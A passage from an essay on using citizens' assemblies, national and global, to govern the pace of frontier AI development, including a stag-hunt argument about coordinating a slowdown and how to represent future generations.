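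The plan would give citizens some control over how AI models behave, without imposing a new legal duty on every company. It would not let them decide whether companies should build more powerful models, which is the decision that matters most to people who fear losing control of AI. Experts in government and industry would also write the training materials, so the plan needs safeguards against experts steering the citizens.

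Democracy Technologies reports that critics accuse citizens' assemblies, whose members are unelected, of taking decisions away from elected representatives, and that such arguments helped persuade Britain's Labour Party to drop a plan to use them. It replies that most assemblies only advise legislators, but this reply accepts that an assembly may have no power.

Ireland has found a better compromise. A citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, which helped bring about a binding referendum in 2018, when voters removed the ban. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. Where a referendum is impractical, a government could at least promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal.

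### People who cannot be in the room

An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no say over the companies responsible. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the race to build AI to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, a smaller but certain catch.

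Suppose the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, the hare is worth 3, and a hunter thinks there is a probability q that the others will stay. Staying is the better choice if

10q > 3, that is, if q is above 30%.

If a slowdown is like the stag in a stag hunt, rivals need enough confidence in one another to join it, but they don't need a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires both inspections and a witness that everyone believes. An assembly might be more credible than inspectors the companies hired, but it would still depend on inspectors, because its members couldn't tell for themselves whether a company was secretly training a new model.

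A fair global assembly would also give little weight to the United States, although Landemore and Tang consider the US and Chinese governments the best placed to influence the AI race. If the assembly had 1,000 members allocated by population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The US government could easily ignore such a body, but it would find it harder to claim that the rest of the world had agreed to the risk. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, initially to discuss climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make such assemblies part of international decisions about AI.

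A citizens' panel can't include people who haven't been born. Organisers can ask some members to argue on their behalf, but those members will have to guess what future people would want, and a transhumanist and a farmer may guess very differently. Parliaments and company boards also leave out future people, so this is no reason to prefer them to a citizens' panel.

A panel can also favour choices that later generations could reverse. Those generations could restart AI development after a pause, but nobody could undo human extinction. This is a strong reason for caution, though members who argue for a long delay on behalf of the unborn would still need to justify it to patients who might die waiting for a cure that AI could have found.
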